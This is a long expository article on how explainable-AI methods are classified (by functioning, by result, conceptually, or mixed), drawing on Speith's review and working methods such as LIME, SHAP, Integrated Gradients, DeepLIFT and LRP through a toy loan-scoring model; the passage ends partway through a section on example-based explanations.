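# Four ways of classifying explainability methods: by functioning, by result, by conceptual dimensions, and mixed

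## Explainability methods and why people classify them

Explainability methods are procedures that produce information meant to make a machine learning model, or one of its outputs, understandable to people. They belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which began in the 1980s and has revived strongly in recent years. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, put the field's yearly output at several hundred publications or more. Many authors have tried to organize the methods into classes, but their classifications differ noticeably. The choice of classification matters because someone looking for a method may well compare only those under the same heading.

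### Models, predictions and black boxes

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input consists of features, which are single values such as the brightness of a pixel or an applicant's income. The output is often a number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The model computes it from the input using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, usually by changing them in small steps until the outputs fit a large collection of examples, and the resulting function is the trained model. The field calls the model's output for a particular input a prediction, even when the model isn't forecasting anything, as when it labels a photograph.

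Some trained models need little explanation. In a linear model, each feature has one weight, and the output is the sum of the weights times the values, plus a constant, so it is easy to see what drove the result. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) put it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep neural network can't serve as its own explanation in this way, because it sends the input through many layers. Each layer mixes the values from the previous layer and then applies a non-linear function to them, so the effect of one pixel can depend on many others. In *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Samek and Müller (2019) trace the common name for such models, "black boxes", to this "nested non-linear structure". A network can be a black box even when its weights are visible, since an engineer may have access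 to all of them and still not know why the network called a photograph a dog. For this reason, Speith objects to using "transparent" as a synonym for "understandable".

A model can get the right answers for the wrong reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out posts, which were not used in training, correctly. But an explanation of a single prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection and presumably had the same quirk, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. Samek and Müller describe a similar case,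 in which the winning entry in an image recognition competition recognised horses by a copyright watermark on many of the horse pictures. Organisers and participants had missed the watermark for years.

People affected by a prediction have their own reasons for wanting an explanation. Samek and Müller give the example of a loan applicant rejected by a bank's AI system who wants to check that the decision complies with anti-discrimination law. They read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving this person, in principle, a right to know the reasons, though they add that it was not yet clear how the requirement would work in practice.

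Samek and Müller concede that the field has no formal and universally agreed definition of an explanation, which is probably one reason why authors sort explanations under different headings. For Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining a prediction means showing someone text or images that convey how the parts of the input relate to the output. Lundberg and Lee require more, since they treat any explanation as itself a model, an interpretable approximation of the original one. A short list of weighted symptoms that explains a diagnosis satisfies both definitions, but a sentence like "with a higher income you would have got the loan" fits the first much better than the second.

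### The basic distinctions

Speith found only a few distinctions that run through the literature he reviewed. One is between ante-hoc and post-hoc explainability. An ante-hoc explainable model is designed to be understandable, such as a small decision tree, where a person can follow the questions one by one to the answer. A post-hoc method explains a model that already exists. For example, someone might train a neural network for accuracy and then apply LIME, which imitates the network with a simpler model. But a decision tree with thousands of branches can be as opaque in practice as a neural network, and may itself need a post-hoc method.

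Many authors assume that ante-hoc models are less accurate, but Speith cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that with enough time and expertise such models can satisfactorily solve most, if not all, machine learning problems. The dispute matters less to people who already have a model that works well, since replacing it may be expensive, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) observe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

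Post-hoc methods differ in what they need from the model. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME is the usual example. A model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model, usually because it uses their internals. DeepLIFT, for instance, passes scores back through the layers of a neural network, so it doesn't work on a model without layers. Some methods can be either, depending on the procedure used. Lundberg and Lee describe two model-agnostic procedures for estimating SHAP scores and four more that each suit a particular type of model.

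The remaining distinction is how much an explanation covers. A local explanation covers one output. An example is a heat map that shows in red which pixels of a photograph counted towards its label. A global explanation covers the whole model, as a complete drawing of a small decision tree does. The same model can be easy to explain locally but hard to explain globally. Nobody can take in a huge decision tree at a glance, but one applicant's path through it may be easy to trace. It is also risky to infer one kind of explanation from the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, features that matter globally may not matter near a given input, and vice versa. Kim and colleagues extend the word "global" to an intermediate case, an explanation that holds for a whole class of inputs, such as all pictures of zebras.

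### Seven methods that recur in the literature

To see how authors classify particular methods, Speith picked seven popular ones. All of them are post-hoc.

- LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. It generates many altered versions of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with the most weight on the versions closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.
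- SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), by Lundberg and Lee, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Each feature gets the change in the expected prediction that comes from learning its value, averaged over all the orders in which one could learn the features.
- Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way.
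- DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) also uses a reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare the activity of every neuron with its activity on the reference input, and pass the differences back through the network to the features.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, passes the output score itself back through the layers by fixed rules. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, used it to show what single pixels contribute to an image classifier's decision. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, who applied it to text, spell out the bookkeeping condition: in every layer the shares must add up to the score.
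- TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the method of Kim and colleagues. A user collects pictures of a concept, say stripes, and TCAV finds the direction inside the network that separates them from random pictures. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in the stripes direction raises the zebra score.
- Counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different in the input for the model to give a certain other output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss them as help for people who want to understand or contest an automated decision, or to alter future ones.

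LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP all produce a score for each input feature, called feature importance or an attribution. TCAV and counterfactual explanations are hard to place in most classifications. TCAV scores a concept that the user defines, and a counterfactual explanation need not contain a score.

### A toy loan model

It is hard to compare methods on a real neural network, because nobody knows independently what a correct explanation of it would be. A model small enough to write down avoids this. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for savings, on scales that start at 0, and computes

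$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2).$$

The bank approves the loan when the score is 0.5 or more. The applicant of interest has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1$, written (1, 1). The sum is 2, which the minimum caps at 1, so the bank approves. Some of the methods also need a baseline, a reference input against which they measure each feature's contribution. Here the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with no income and no savings, whose score is 0 and whom the bank refuses. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the use of baselines by arguing that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. For object recognition, they suggest an all-black image as the baseline.

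This model saturates. Once income and savings together reach 1, more of either makes no difference to the score, and the applicant at (1, 1) is well inside this flat region. Swapping the values of the two features also never changes the score. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with the same behaviour, input and reference to show where rival methods go wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues have a single-feature version, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$, which they evaluate at $x = 2$ against a baseline of 0. Replacing $x$ with $x_1 + x_2$ gives the loan model, and the applicant's total of 2 matches their input. Written this way, the loan model is also a very small neural network, because $\max(0, z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Methods that require layers can therefore work on it.

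This formula is short enough to understand without an explainability method. That makes it a fair test, because a reader can compare any explanation of the approval with the formula and judge whether the explanation misleads. The model doesn't show the difficulties that come with size, such as the amount of computation needed to produce an explanation over thousands of pixels.

### What a classification can look like

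A hundred methods make 4,950 pairs, too many to compare one by one. Grouping them into classes reduces the work if one can infer something about a method from its class. For example, Lundberg and Lee define a class of methods, additive feature attribution, whose explanations take the form of a constant plus one term for each feature present. LIME, DeepLIFT and LRP all belong to it, although their procedures look quite different. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once one has fixed how to represent a missing feature, only one member of the class can have all three properties they consider desirable. Anyone who places a new method in the class therefore learns something about it immediately. Most classes in the literature are defined more loosely, so it is less certain how much one can infer from them.

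Classifications have two basic forms, trees and sets of dimensions. A tree might first divide methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, then divide the post-hoc branch into model-agnostic and model-specific, and so on down to individual methods. Each division applies only within its own branch. A dimension is a question asked about every method, with its own list of possible answers. A set of dimensions can be laid out as a table with a row for each method and a column for each question, and adding a column doesn't change the existing ones.

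Classifying methods by stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), applicability (model-agnostic or model-specific) and scope (local or global) gives six possible combinations. Three independent dimensions with two values each would give eight, but these dimensions are partly hierarchical because the applicability question only arises for post-hoc methods. Post-hoc methods therefore have four possible combinations and ante-hoc methods have two.

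In a classification of any shape, it matters whether the categories are mutually exclusive, meaning that no method falls under more than one, and exhaustive, meaning that every method falls under at least one. If the only two categories are "feature importance" and "surrogate model" (a simple, readable model that imitates the one under study), they are not mutually exclusive, because LIME builds a surrogate whose coefficients are feature importances. They are not exhaustive either, because a method that explains a model by showing typical training examples fits neither category. A classification with either defect can still be useful if the author admits it. A spreadsheet can show overlap because a cell can hold two answers, but a tree in which every method hangs from one branch suggests that the categories are exclusive, even if the author didn't mean that. Speith complains that authors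 often present categories as exclusive when one method could go into several.

### Speith's review of eleven papers

Speith, then at Saarland University, knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented some form of taxonomy of explainability methods, so he set out to classify the taxonomies themselves. He took eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose, contain or refer to taxonomies. He first looked for distinctions they shared, then identified the main principle each paper used to sort methods, and found four approaches.

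The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information from the model, for instance by altering the input and observing the output. The result-based approach sorts them by what they produce, such as feature importance, a surrogate model or an example. The conceptual approach classifies each method along several separate dimensions, the core ones being stage, applicability and scope. The mixed approach uses a single tree that starts with the ante-hoc/post-hoc and model-agnostic/model-specific distinctions and places categories of several different kinds side by side at the bottom.

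Five of the papers take the conceptual approach and four take the mixed approach. The functioning-based approach has only one paper, by Samek and Müller, and the result-based approach has only a 2021 article by John McDermid and colleagues on the technical and ethical sides of explainability. The split is uneven because, as Speith acknowledges, he found two groups of similar papers and two others that fit neither.

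He also acknowledges that his survey is "by no means a systematic review". He says he concentrated on representative papers, but he reports no search procedure and no criteria for what made a paper representative. There is also no sign that a second reader sorted the papers independently to see whether the same four groups emerged. He claims that his points are general enough to hold for taxonomies he did not consider. This is plausible for some of his points, because one published example is enough to establish that a way of sorting exists, and anyone can check the cases he tabulates in which authors classify the same method differently. But the counts of five, four, one and one do not show how popular the approaches are.

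The functioning-based and result-based approaches each draw on a single paper, and neither paper fits its approach perfectly. Samek and Müller include a category for surrogates, which Speith regards as a kind of result, so he leaves it out of his functioning-based scheme and adds two categories from a paper he counts as mixed. McDermid and colleagues subdivide feature importance methods by how they function. The functioning-based approach is therefore partly Speith's own construction, and it follows a single criterion more closely than the paper it came from. This doesn't make it less useful, and he relies on it when he later proposes a taxonomy that combines the approaches. But an objection to his version doesn't necessarily apply to Samek and Müller's.

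## Classifying by functioning: how a method gets its information

Some methods cover parts of a photograph and record how the model's score changes. The functioning-based approach groups these with other methods that alter inputs, regardless of what they show the user. Speith concedes that "functioning" is hard to define precisely, and he explains it mostly through examples.

Classifying by functioning groups methods by how they get their information, not by the architecture of the model they explain, such as a neural network or a decision tree. The same method can work on several architectures. Samek and Müller report that LRP works on ordinary deep networks, on networks that process sequences, on support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and on clustering, once someone has rewritten the model as a neural network. In each case LRP functions the same way, by passing a score backwards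 according to fixed rules. Two methods can also explain the same network but function quite differently. One of Speith's five categories does involve architecture, but it is for methods that change the architecture.

### Samek and Müller's four groups

Samek and Müller's overview, which they don't present as a complete survey, has four groups.

Methods in the first group, explaining with surrogates, approximate the complex model near one input with a simple function that people can read. LIME is the main example. Samek and Müller also discuss SmoothGrad here because it too samples inputs near the original, although it uses them to estimate the gradient, meaning how steeply the output responds to each feature.

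The second group, explaining with local perturbations, covers methods that analyse how the model responds to local changes in the input. It is a broad group:

- Sensitivity analysis uses the gradient itself.
- Occlusion masks part of the input and measures the effect on the output.
- Prediction Difference Analysis removes a pixel's information in a subtler way, by drawing replacement values that depend on the surrounding pixels.
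- The meaningful perturbation method searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the score low.
- Activation maximization goes the other way. It starts from a grey image and looks for the smallest change that makes the score high, which yields a kind of prototype, such as the network's typical car.

Methods in the third group, leveraging structure, use the model's internal structure to propagate information from the output back to the input. Besides LRP, the group includes deconvolution and guided backpropagation. According to Samek and Müller, the latter two identify patterns in the input that relate to the output, but don't measure how much each feature contributed.

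The fourth group is meta-explanations. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) clusters the heat maps of many individual images, so that each cluster represents one strategy of the classifier. For the horse classifier with the copyright watermarks, it produced four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and similar surroundings. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag, in portrait and in landscape format. Someone looking at one heat map at a time could find the tag, but would not easily see the classifier's separate strategies. Samek and Müller also include in this group methods that interpret a network in terms of human concepts, such as network dissection, which measures what concepts individual neurons encode.

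These groups overlap even in the work that proposed them. SmoothGrad, for instance, appears again in the second group, among the variants of sensitivity analysis.

### Speith's five categories

Speith keeps all of these groups except surrogates, because a surrogate is a result that a method can reach in several ways, for example by perturbing inputs or by using the model's structure. He recognises that the same objection could also be made to meta-explanations, and gives two replies. The first is that forming a meta-explanation often yields feature importance scores, so the product already has its own name. The second is that words ending in "-ion" can refer to a process as well as a product. The first reply isn't convincing, because LIME's surrogate also ends up as a set of feature scores, so Speith could have kept surrogates on the same grounds.

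He also defines meta-explanations more narrowly than Samek and Müller do, as methods that analyze only the explanations other methods have generated, not the model itself. SpRAy fits this definition because it analyzes heat maps, but network dissection doesn't because it examines the neurons directly and needs no earlier explanation.

Speith then adds two categories from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a review of roughly 400 contributions. One is architecture modification. Some researchers, for example, added a global average pooling layer near the end of an image network. This layer reduces each of the network's last internal maps of the image to its average. The researchers could then project the output layer's weights back onto those maps to see which regions of a picture mattered for a given class. The review also cites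 RETAIN, a network for sequences with a built-in attention mechanism that detects which past patterns were influential.

Architecture modification doesn't fit Speith's definition of functioning well, because altering a network doesn't extract information from it but makes extraction easier for a later step. Speith more or less acknowledges this when he writes that modification can improve the explanations other methods produce, or even lead to an ante-hoc explainable model. The explanation is also about the altered network, so a bank can't use it to explain a decision its old network made last year.

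The other addition is examples. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe explanation by example as extracting data examples that relate to the model's result and help people understand the model. Speith includes the category because many ways of finding such examples fit none of his other categories. That is a good reason for a leftover category, but "examples" still describes a method's output rather than how it gets its information. Samek and Müller treat representative examples as one kind of information an explanation can contain, and their overview omits the methods for finding them.

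Only local perturbations and leveraging structure clearly fit the definition. Most of the well-known attribution methods belong to one of these two categories.

### Changing the input

The toy loan model $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ gives the applicant at (1, 1) a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0. How much of the applicant's score should we attribute to income, and how much to savings?

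**Gradient.** The gradient consists of one partial derivative per feature, the rate at which the score rises when that feature rises by a tiny amount and the other stays put. For the loan model,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 + x_2 > 1. \end{cases}$$

The applicant's total is 2, so the gradient is (0, 0). Some methods multiply the gradient by the feature values, but here the result is still zero, since 0 × 1 = 0. The gradient correctly indicates that slightly more income wouldn't raise the score, but it doesn't explain why the bank approved the loan. Samek and Müller note that, in general, sensitivity analysis explains the change in a prediction and not the prediction itself.

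**Occlusion.** Here the change is larger. Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline value and records the drop in the score:

$$o_1 = f(1, 1) - f(0, 1) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

$$o_2 = f(1, 1) - f(1, 0) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The result is (0, 0) again. Either feature alone gives the full score, so removing one doesn't change the score. Removing both would lower it from 1 to 0, but occluding one feature at a time never tests that case.

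**Shapley values.** These do include such cases, because they consider every set of features that could already be present when feature $i$ arrives. Lundberg and Lee give the classic formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

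The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP's expected predictions require data, which the toy model doesn't have, so in this calculation an absent feature simply takes its baseline value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the single-reference value and list it as one of three common choices. It gives $v(\varnothing) = f(0,0) = 0$, while $v(\{1\})$, $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ all equal 1. With two features both weights are ½, so

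$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - 1) = 0.5.$$

Savings gets the same value by symmetry, so the result is (0.5, 0.5). The second bracket is the occlusion result. Occlusion leaves out the first bracket, which is what income adds when savings are missing too.

**Integrated Gradients.** For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature $i$ as

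$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the loan model the point at position $\alpha$ on the straight line from the baseline to the applicant is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, whose total is $2\alpha$. For the first half of the way the total is below 1 and each partial derivative is 1. For the second half it is 0. (The derivative doesn't exist exactly at the halfway point, but a single point makes no difference to an integral.) So

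$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0) \times \left(\int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0 \, d\alpha\right) = 0.5,$$

and the same for savings. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which covers the usual deep networks.

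### Passing scores back through the layers

Written as a network, the loan model computes $u = 1 - x_1 - x_2$, applies a ReLU to get $h = \max(0, u)$, and outputs $y = 1 - h$.

**DeepLIFT.** For the loan applicant, the comparison with the baseline comes out as follows.

| | $u$ | $h$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Applicant (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −2 | −1 | 1 |

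For each step, Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier, which is the contribution of a difference divided by the difference itself. For a linear step the multiplier is just the weight, so it is −1 from either feature to $u$ and −1 from $h$ to $y$. For a non-linear step with a single input, the rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in output over the change in input:

$$m_{uh} = \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta u} = \frac{-1}{-2} = 0.5.$$

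Multipliers chain together like derivatives. From income to the output, the multiplier is $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Income differs from its baseline by 1, so it contributes 0.5, as does savings.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** In LRP, the score on its way back through the layers goes by the name of relevance. *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment*, which used LRP on a network that assesses people's balance as they walk, states the basic rule. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, then neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

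$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to $j$ when the network computed its output, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions to $j$. Each neuron adds up what it receives and passes it on in the same way. Suppose $j$ has relevance 0.8 and two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to it. They get three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, 0.6 and 0.2, and the total stays at 0.8.

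The division becomes unstable when $z_j$ is close to zero. A common variant, the ε-rule, avoids this by adding a small amount ε, with the same sign as $z_j$, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used this rule with ε = 1 in the final layer of a network that classifies tissue images, and a different rule in the convolutional layers. With ε = 1, the two neurons in the example would get 0.48 and 0.16, and 0.16 of the relevance would be lost. "LRP" refers to a family of rules, and a result obtained with one needn't hold for another.

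The basic rule gives no usable answer for the loan applicant. The neuron $h$ is at 0, so it contributed nothing to the output, which comes entirely from the constant 1. The neuron's share is 0 divided by 0. Shrikumar and colleagues cite a related finding that the original LRP rules, without the modifications for numerical stability, give the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. Gradient times input is zero for this applicant.

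### Where gradients belong

Samek and Müller classify gradients as local perturbations, while Speith classifies them as leveraging structure and uses them as his example of how to do so in a deep network. There is a good argument for each classification.

Samek and Müller can appeal to the definition of a derivative as the response to a very small change. Estimating one doesn't require looking inside the model. A person who can only submit applications to the bank's system could raise income from 1 to 1.001, see that the score stays at 1, and conclude that the derivative is 0. The gradient also carries no information about the network's internal arrangement. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two networks with the same output for every input also have the same gradients. They show that LRP and DeepLIFT scores can differ between such networks.

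Speith can appeal to how software actually computes the gradient of a network. It multiplies the derivatives of the individual steps, working back from the output. For the loan network that means $(-1) \times 0 \times (-1) = 0$, because a ReLU with a negative input has slope 0. This is the DeepLIFT calculation with one number changed, the 0.5 in the middle. Shrikumar and colleagues accordingly file gradients under backpropagation, together with deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The three differ only in what they do at a ReLU on the way back:

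- The gradient method blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative when the network computed its output.
- Deconvolution blocks it if the signal itself is negative.
- Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case.

Samek and Müller classify deconvolution and guided backpropagation as methods that leverage structure, but classify the gradient as a perturbation method, even though the procedures differ in only one rule.

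The disagreement comes from an ambiguity in Speith's definition. "How a method extracts information" can refer to either the quantity the method measures or the procedure it uses to compute that quantity, and the definition doesn't specify which. The gradient measures a response to perturbation, but in practice computers calculate it by propagation. The same ambiguity affects every method built on gradients, including Integrated Gradients, which authors also classify differently.

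The computing procedure is the better guide to how much computation and what access a method needs, while the quantity measured is the better guide to what kind of question its scores can be used to answer. By the quantity measured, the gradient is closer to occlusion, since both measure how the output responds to changes in the input the model was given. Sarpong and Commey group gradient and backpropagation attribution methods in one family and perturbation methods in another, which agrees with Speith.

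### What functioning tells a developer

Speith recommends this approach for people who want to develop explainability methods, because it quickly shows them what principles they can build on. This is his opinion, and he cites no study of developers, but it seems reasonable given the mechanisms described above. The approach can also help engineers who aren't developing new methods, because knowing how a method functions lets them work out what access it needs, roughly how much computation it takes and where it is likely to go wrong.

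The methods differ greatly in how much access to the model and how much computation they need. In the table, a forward pass is one ordinary computation of the output, and a backward pass is one run from the output back to the input.

| Method | Access to the model | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass per masked part, plus one for the original |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only, if absent features take baseline values | One forward pass for each of $2^n$ sets of $n$ features |
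| Gradient | Derivatives | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives | 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| DeepLIFT | Layers and their activations | One backward pass, after forward passes for the input and the baseline |
| LRP | Layers and their activations | One forward and one backward pass |

These differences don't matter for two features, but Sundararajan and colleagues consider an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has 10,000 features and therefore too many sets of features to evaluate them all. Sampling orderings of the features still takes 10,000 calls to the network per ordering, whereas Integrated Gradients needs at most a few hundred calls in total. The categories are too coarse to predict exactly how much computation a method needs. Occlusion with a few dozen large patches needs little, while the optimisation-based methods in the same category can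 need a great deal. According to figures Samek and Müller cite, LIME, which also works by querying the model, took several minutes to explain a single prediction of the image network GoogleNet. Those figures are from before 2020 and faster hardware will have reduced them, but LIME still needs many queries.

Knowing how a method works also helps identify how it typically fails. Methods that blank out features may give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the score then drops, the feature may have been important, or the model may just be reacting to an unusual input. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about Shapley values, because calculating them involves running the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline, but they present it as speculation.

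Gradients have the saturation problem shown in the loan model, and they can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a single ReLU that outputs 0 until its input $x$ reaches 10 and $x - 10$ after that. Gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0 just below 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output has barely changed. It offsets the higher score by assigning −10 to the constant. DeepLIFT, with a reference of 0, gives the feature a score close to 0 on both sides of 10.

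Propagation methods depend on how a network is implemented. Training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and LRP or DeepLIFT may then explain identical predictions differently. Samek and Müller say that LRP gives good explanations with very little computation, and that it avoids the discontinuities of gradients because it doesn't rely on them. Both co-wrote the original LRP paper. Their claim about gradients fits poorly with the equivalence between the original rules and gradient times input, though it may well hold for later rules.

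Sarpong and Commey take this approach further than Speith's categories allow, describing every local attribution method by five mathematical choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what reference to compare with, which path to move along, which perturbations to sample, and what quantity to conserve while propagating. They trace known failures, such as scores that change with the baseline, to these choices. A method can involve more than one of them. DeepLIFT, for instance, needs both a reference and a conservation rule. Knowing this is probably more useful for debugging an attribution than knowing that DeepLIFT "leverages structure". But the scheme is much narrower than Speith's, because it covers only methods that split a single prediction into scores for its features. It leaves out counterfactuals, examples and most of what Samek and Müller call meta-explanations.

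### What functioning leaves out

Methods that work in similar ways can produce different kinds of explanation, so classifying them by functioning doesn't show what the user will receive. Samek and Müller's scheme places both occlusion and activation maximization under local perturbations, but occlusion produces a map of which parts of one photograph mattered, while activation maximization produces an artificial picture that isn't about any particular photograph. A doctor who wants to know why the system flagged a patient's scan can use the map but has little use for the picture. LIME also perturbs inputs, but it produces a small linear model.

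Methods from different categories can also produce the same kind of result. Lundberg and Lee estimate SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, which needs only the model's outputs for many altered inputs, and with Deep SHAP, which passes multipliers back through the layers as DeepLIFT does. In Speith's terms, Kernel SHAP is a perturbation method and Deep SHAP leverages structure. Both return one score per feature, and a loan officer reading "income 0.5, savings 0.5" couldn't tell which method produced the scores.

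Samek and Müller discuss separately who receives an explanation, what information it contains and what purpose it serves. They did not intend their four groups to cover these questions. They suggest, for example, that ordinary users may be content with a coarse, smoothed heat map, while developers may want to see every pixel, including the evidence against the prediction. An engineer could prepare both maps from the same LRP run, so classifying by functioning would not distinguish them.

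## Classifying by result: what a method delivers

The result-based approach classifies explainability methods by what they produce. Speith gives it three classes: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. A loan officer who reads "income 0.5, savings 0.5", for instance, has a feature importance explanation, whichever method computed the scores.

Speith attributes the approach to McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), whose article *Artificial intelligence explainability* concerns critical systems such as medical software and automated cars. But the article has only two classes for complex models, feature importance and examples. It mentions surrogates in a single sentence, as a use of simple models like decision trees, and puts LIME under feature importance. Speith evidently noticed that it has no surrogate class, because he leaves the surrogate row blank for this article in his comparison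 of category names. The third class is therefore his addition. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) gives it some support, since it also separates fitting a surrogate, whether to the whole model or to a small region, from generating an explanation directly.

### Surrogate models and how LIME fits one

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) divides surrogate explanation into three steps: sample inputs and label them with the original model's outputs, fit a simple model to the labelled inputs, and extract an explanation from the simple model.

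LIME begins by describing the input in terms people can understand. For a text, this is a list of switches, one per word, and for an image, one per patch of similar pixels. A switch is 1 if the word or patch is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME turns off random sets of switches and runs the original model $f$ on each altered version $z$. It then weights each version by its closeness to the original input $x$:

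$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$, the kernel width, determines how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. Finally, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z'$ is the list of switches for $z$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models and set the penalty so that it rules out any model with more than a chosen number of features. They acknowledge that the switches limit what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch is responsible, and switching patches off won't reveal the reason.

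For the loan applicant at (1, 1), let "on" mean the applicant's own value and "off" the baseline value of 0. There are only four combinations, so no sampling is necessary. If all four have equal weight, the coefficient for income is the average score with income on minus the average with income off, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Savings gets the same. The average of the four scores is 0.75, which fixes the constant at 0.25:

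$$g(z_1, z_2) = 0.25 + 0.5\,z_1 + 0.5\,z_2.$$

| Income | Savings | True score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.75 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.75 |
| on | on | 1 | 1.25 |

The surrogate explains the approval fairly well but the score poorly. Its scores give the right decision in all four cases, since the bank approves at 0.5 or more, but its score for the applicant's own case, in the last row, is 1.25, which the bank's formula can never produce.

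LIME wouldn't weight the four cases equally, though. Suppose each switch that is off multiplies the weight by a number $a$ between 0 and 1, as the formula for $\pi_x$ does if the squared distance is the number of switches turned off. The coefficient of each feature is then $a/(1+a)$. This is 0.5 when $a = 1$ and one third when $a = ½$, and it approaches 0, the occlusion result, as $a$ approaches 0. So the importance of income can fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5 depending on the kernel width, and nothing about the applicant or the bank determines which width is right.

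Wachter and colleagues make the same point with a curve of one variable. When they fitted a straight line over different ranges with the same centre, the line went from rising to falling. Laugel and colleagues found a related problem in the LIME software for tabular data, which samples from the whole dataset regardless of which input needs explaining and relies on the weights alone to keep the fit local. They tested it on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. For three widely separated points, LIME produced boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's real boundary ran differently near each one. They proposed sampling around the nearest place where the prediction changes. On a credit dataset, this raised the average agreement between surrogate and model near the input from 0.67 to 0.85, whereas narrowing the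 kernel raised it only to 0.70. They also devised the measure of agreement themselves, so a different measure might show a smaller improvement.

### Examples, from prototypes to counterfactuals

McDermid and colleagues justify the example class by the way people reason from similar situations, as judges do when they rely on precedents. The class is rather mixed:

- A prototype is a representative case. Speith mentions training examples that the model assigns to a class with particularly high certainty.
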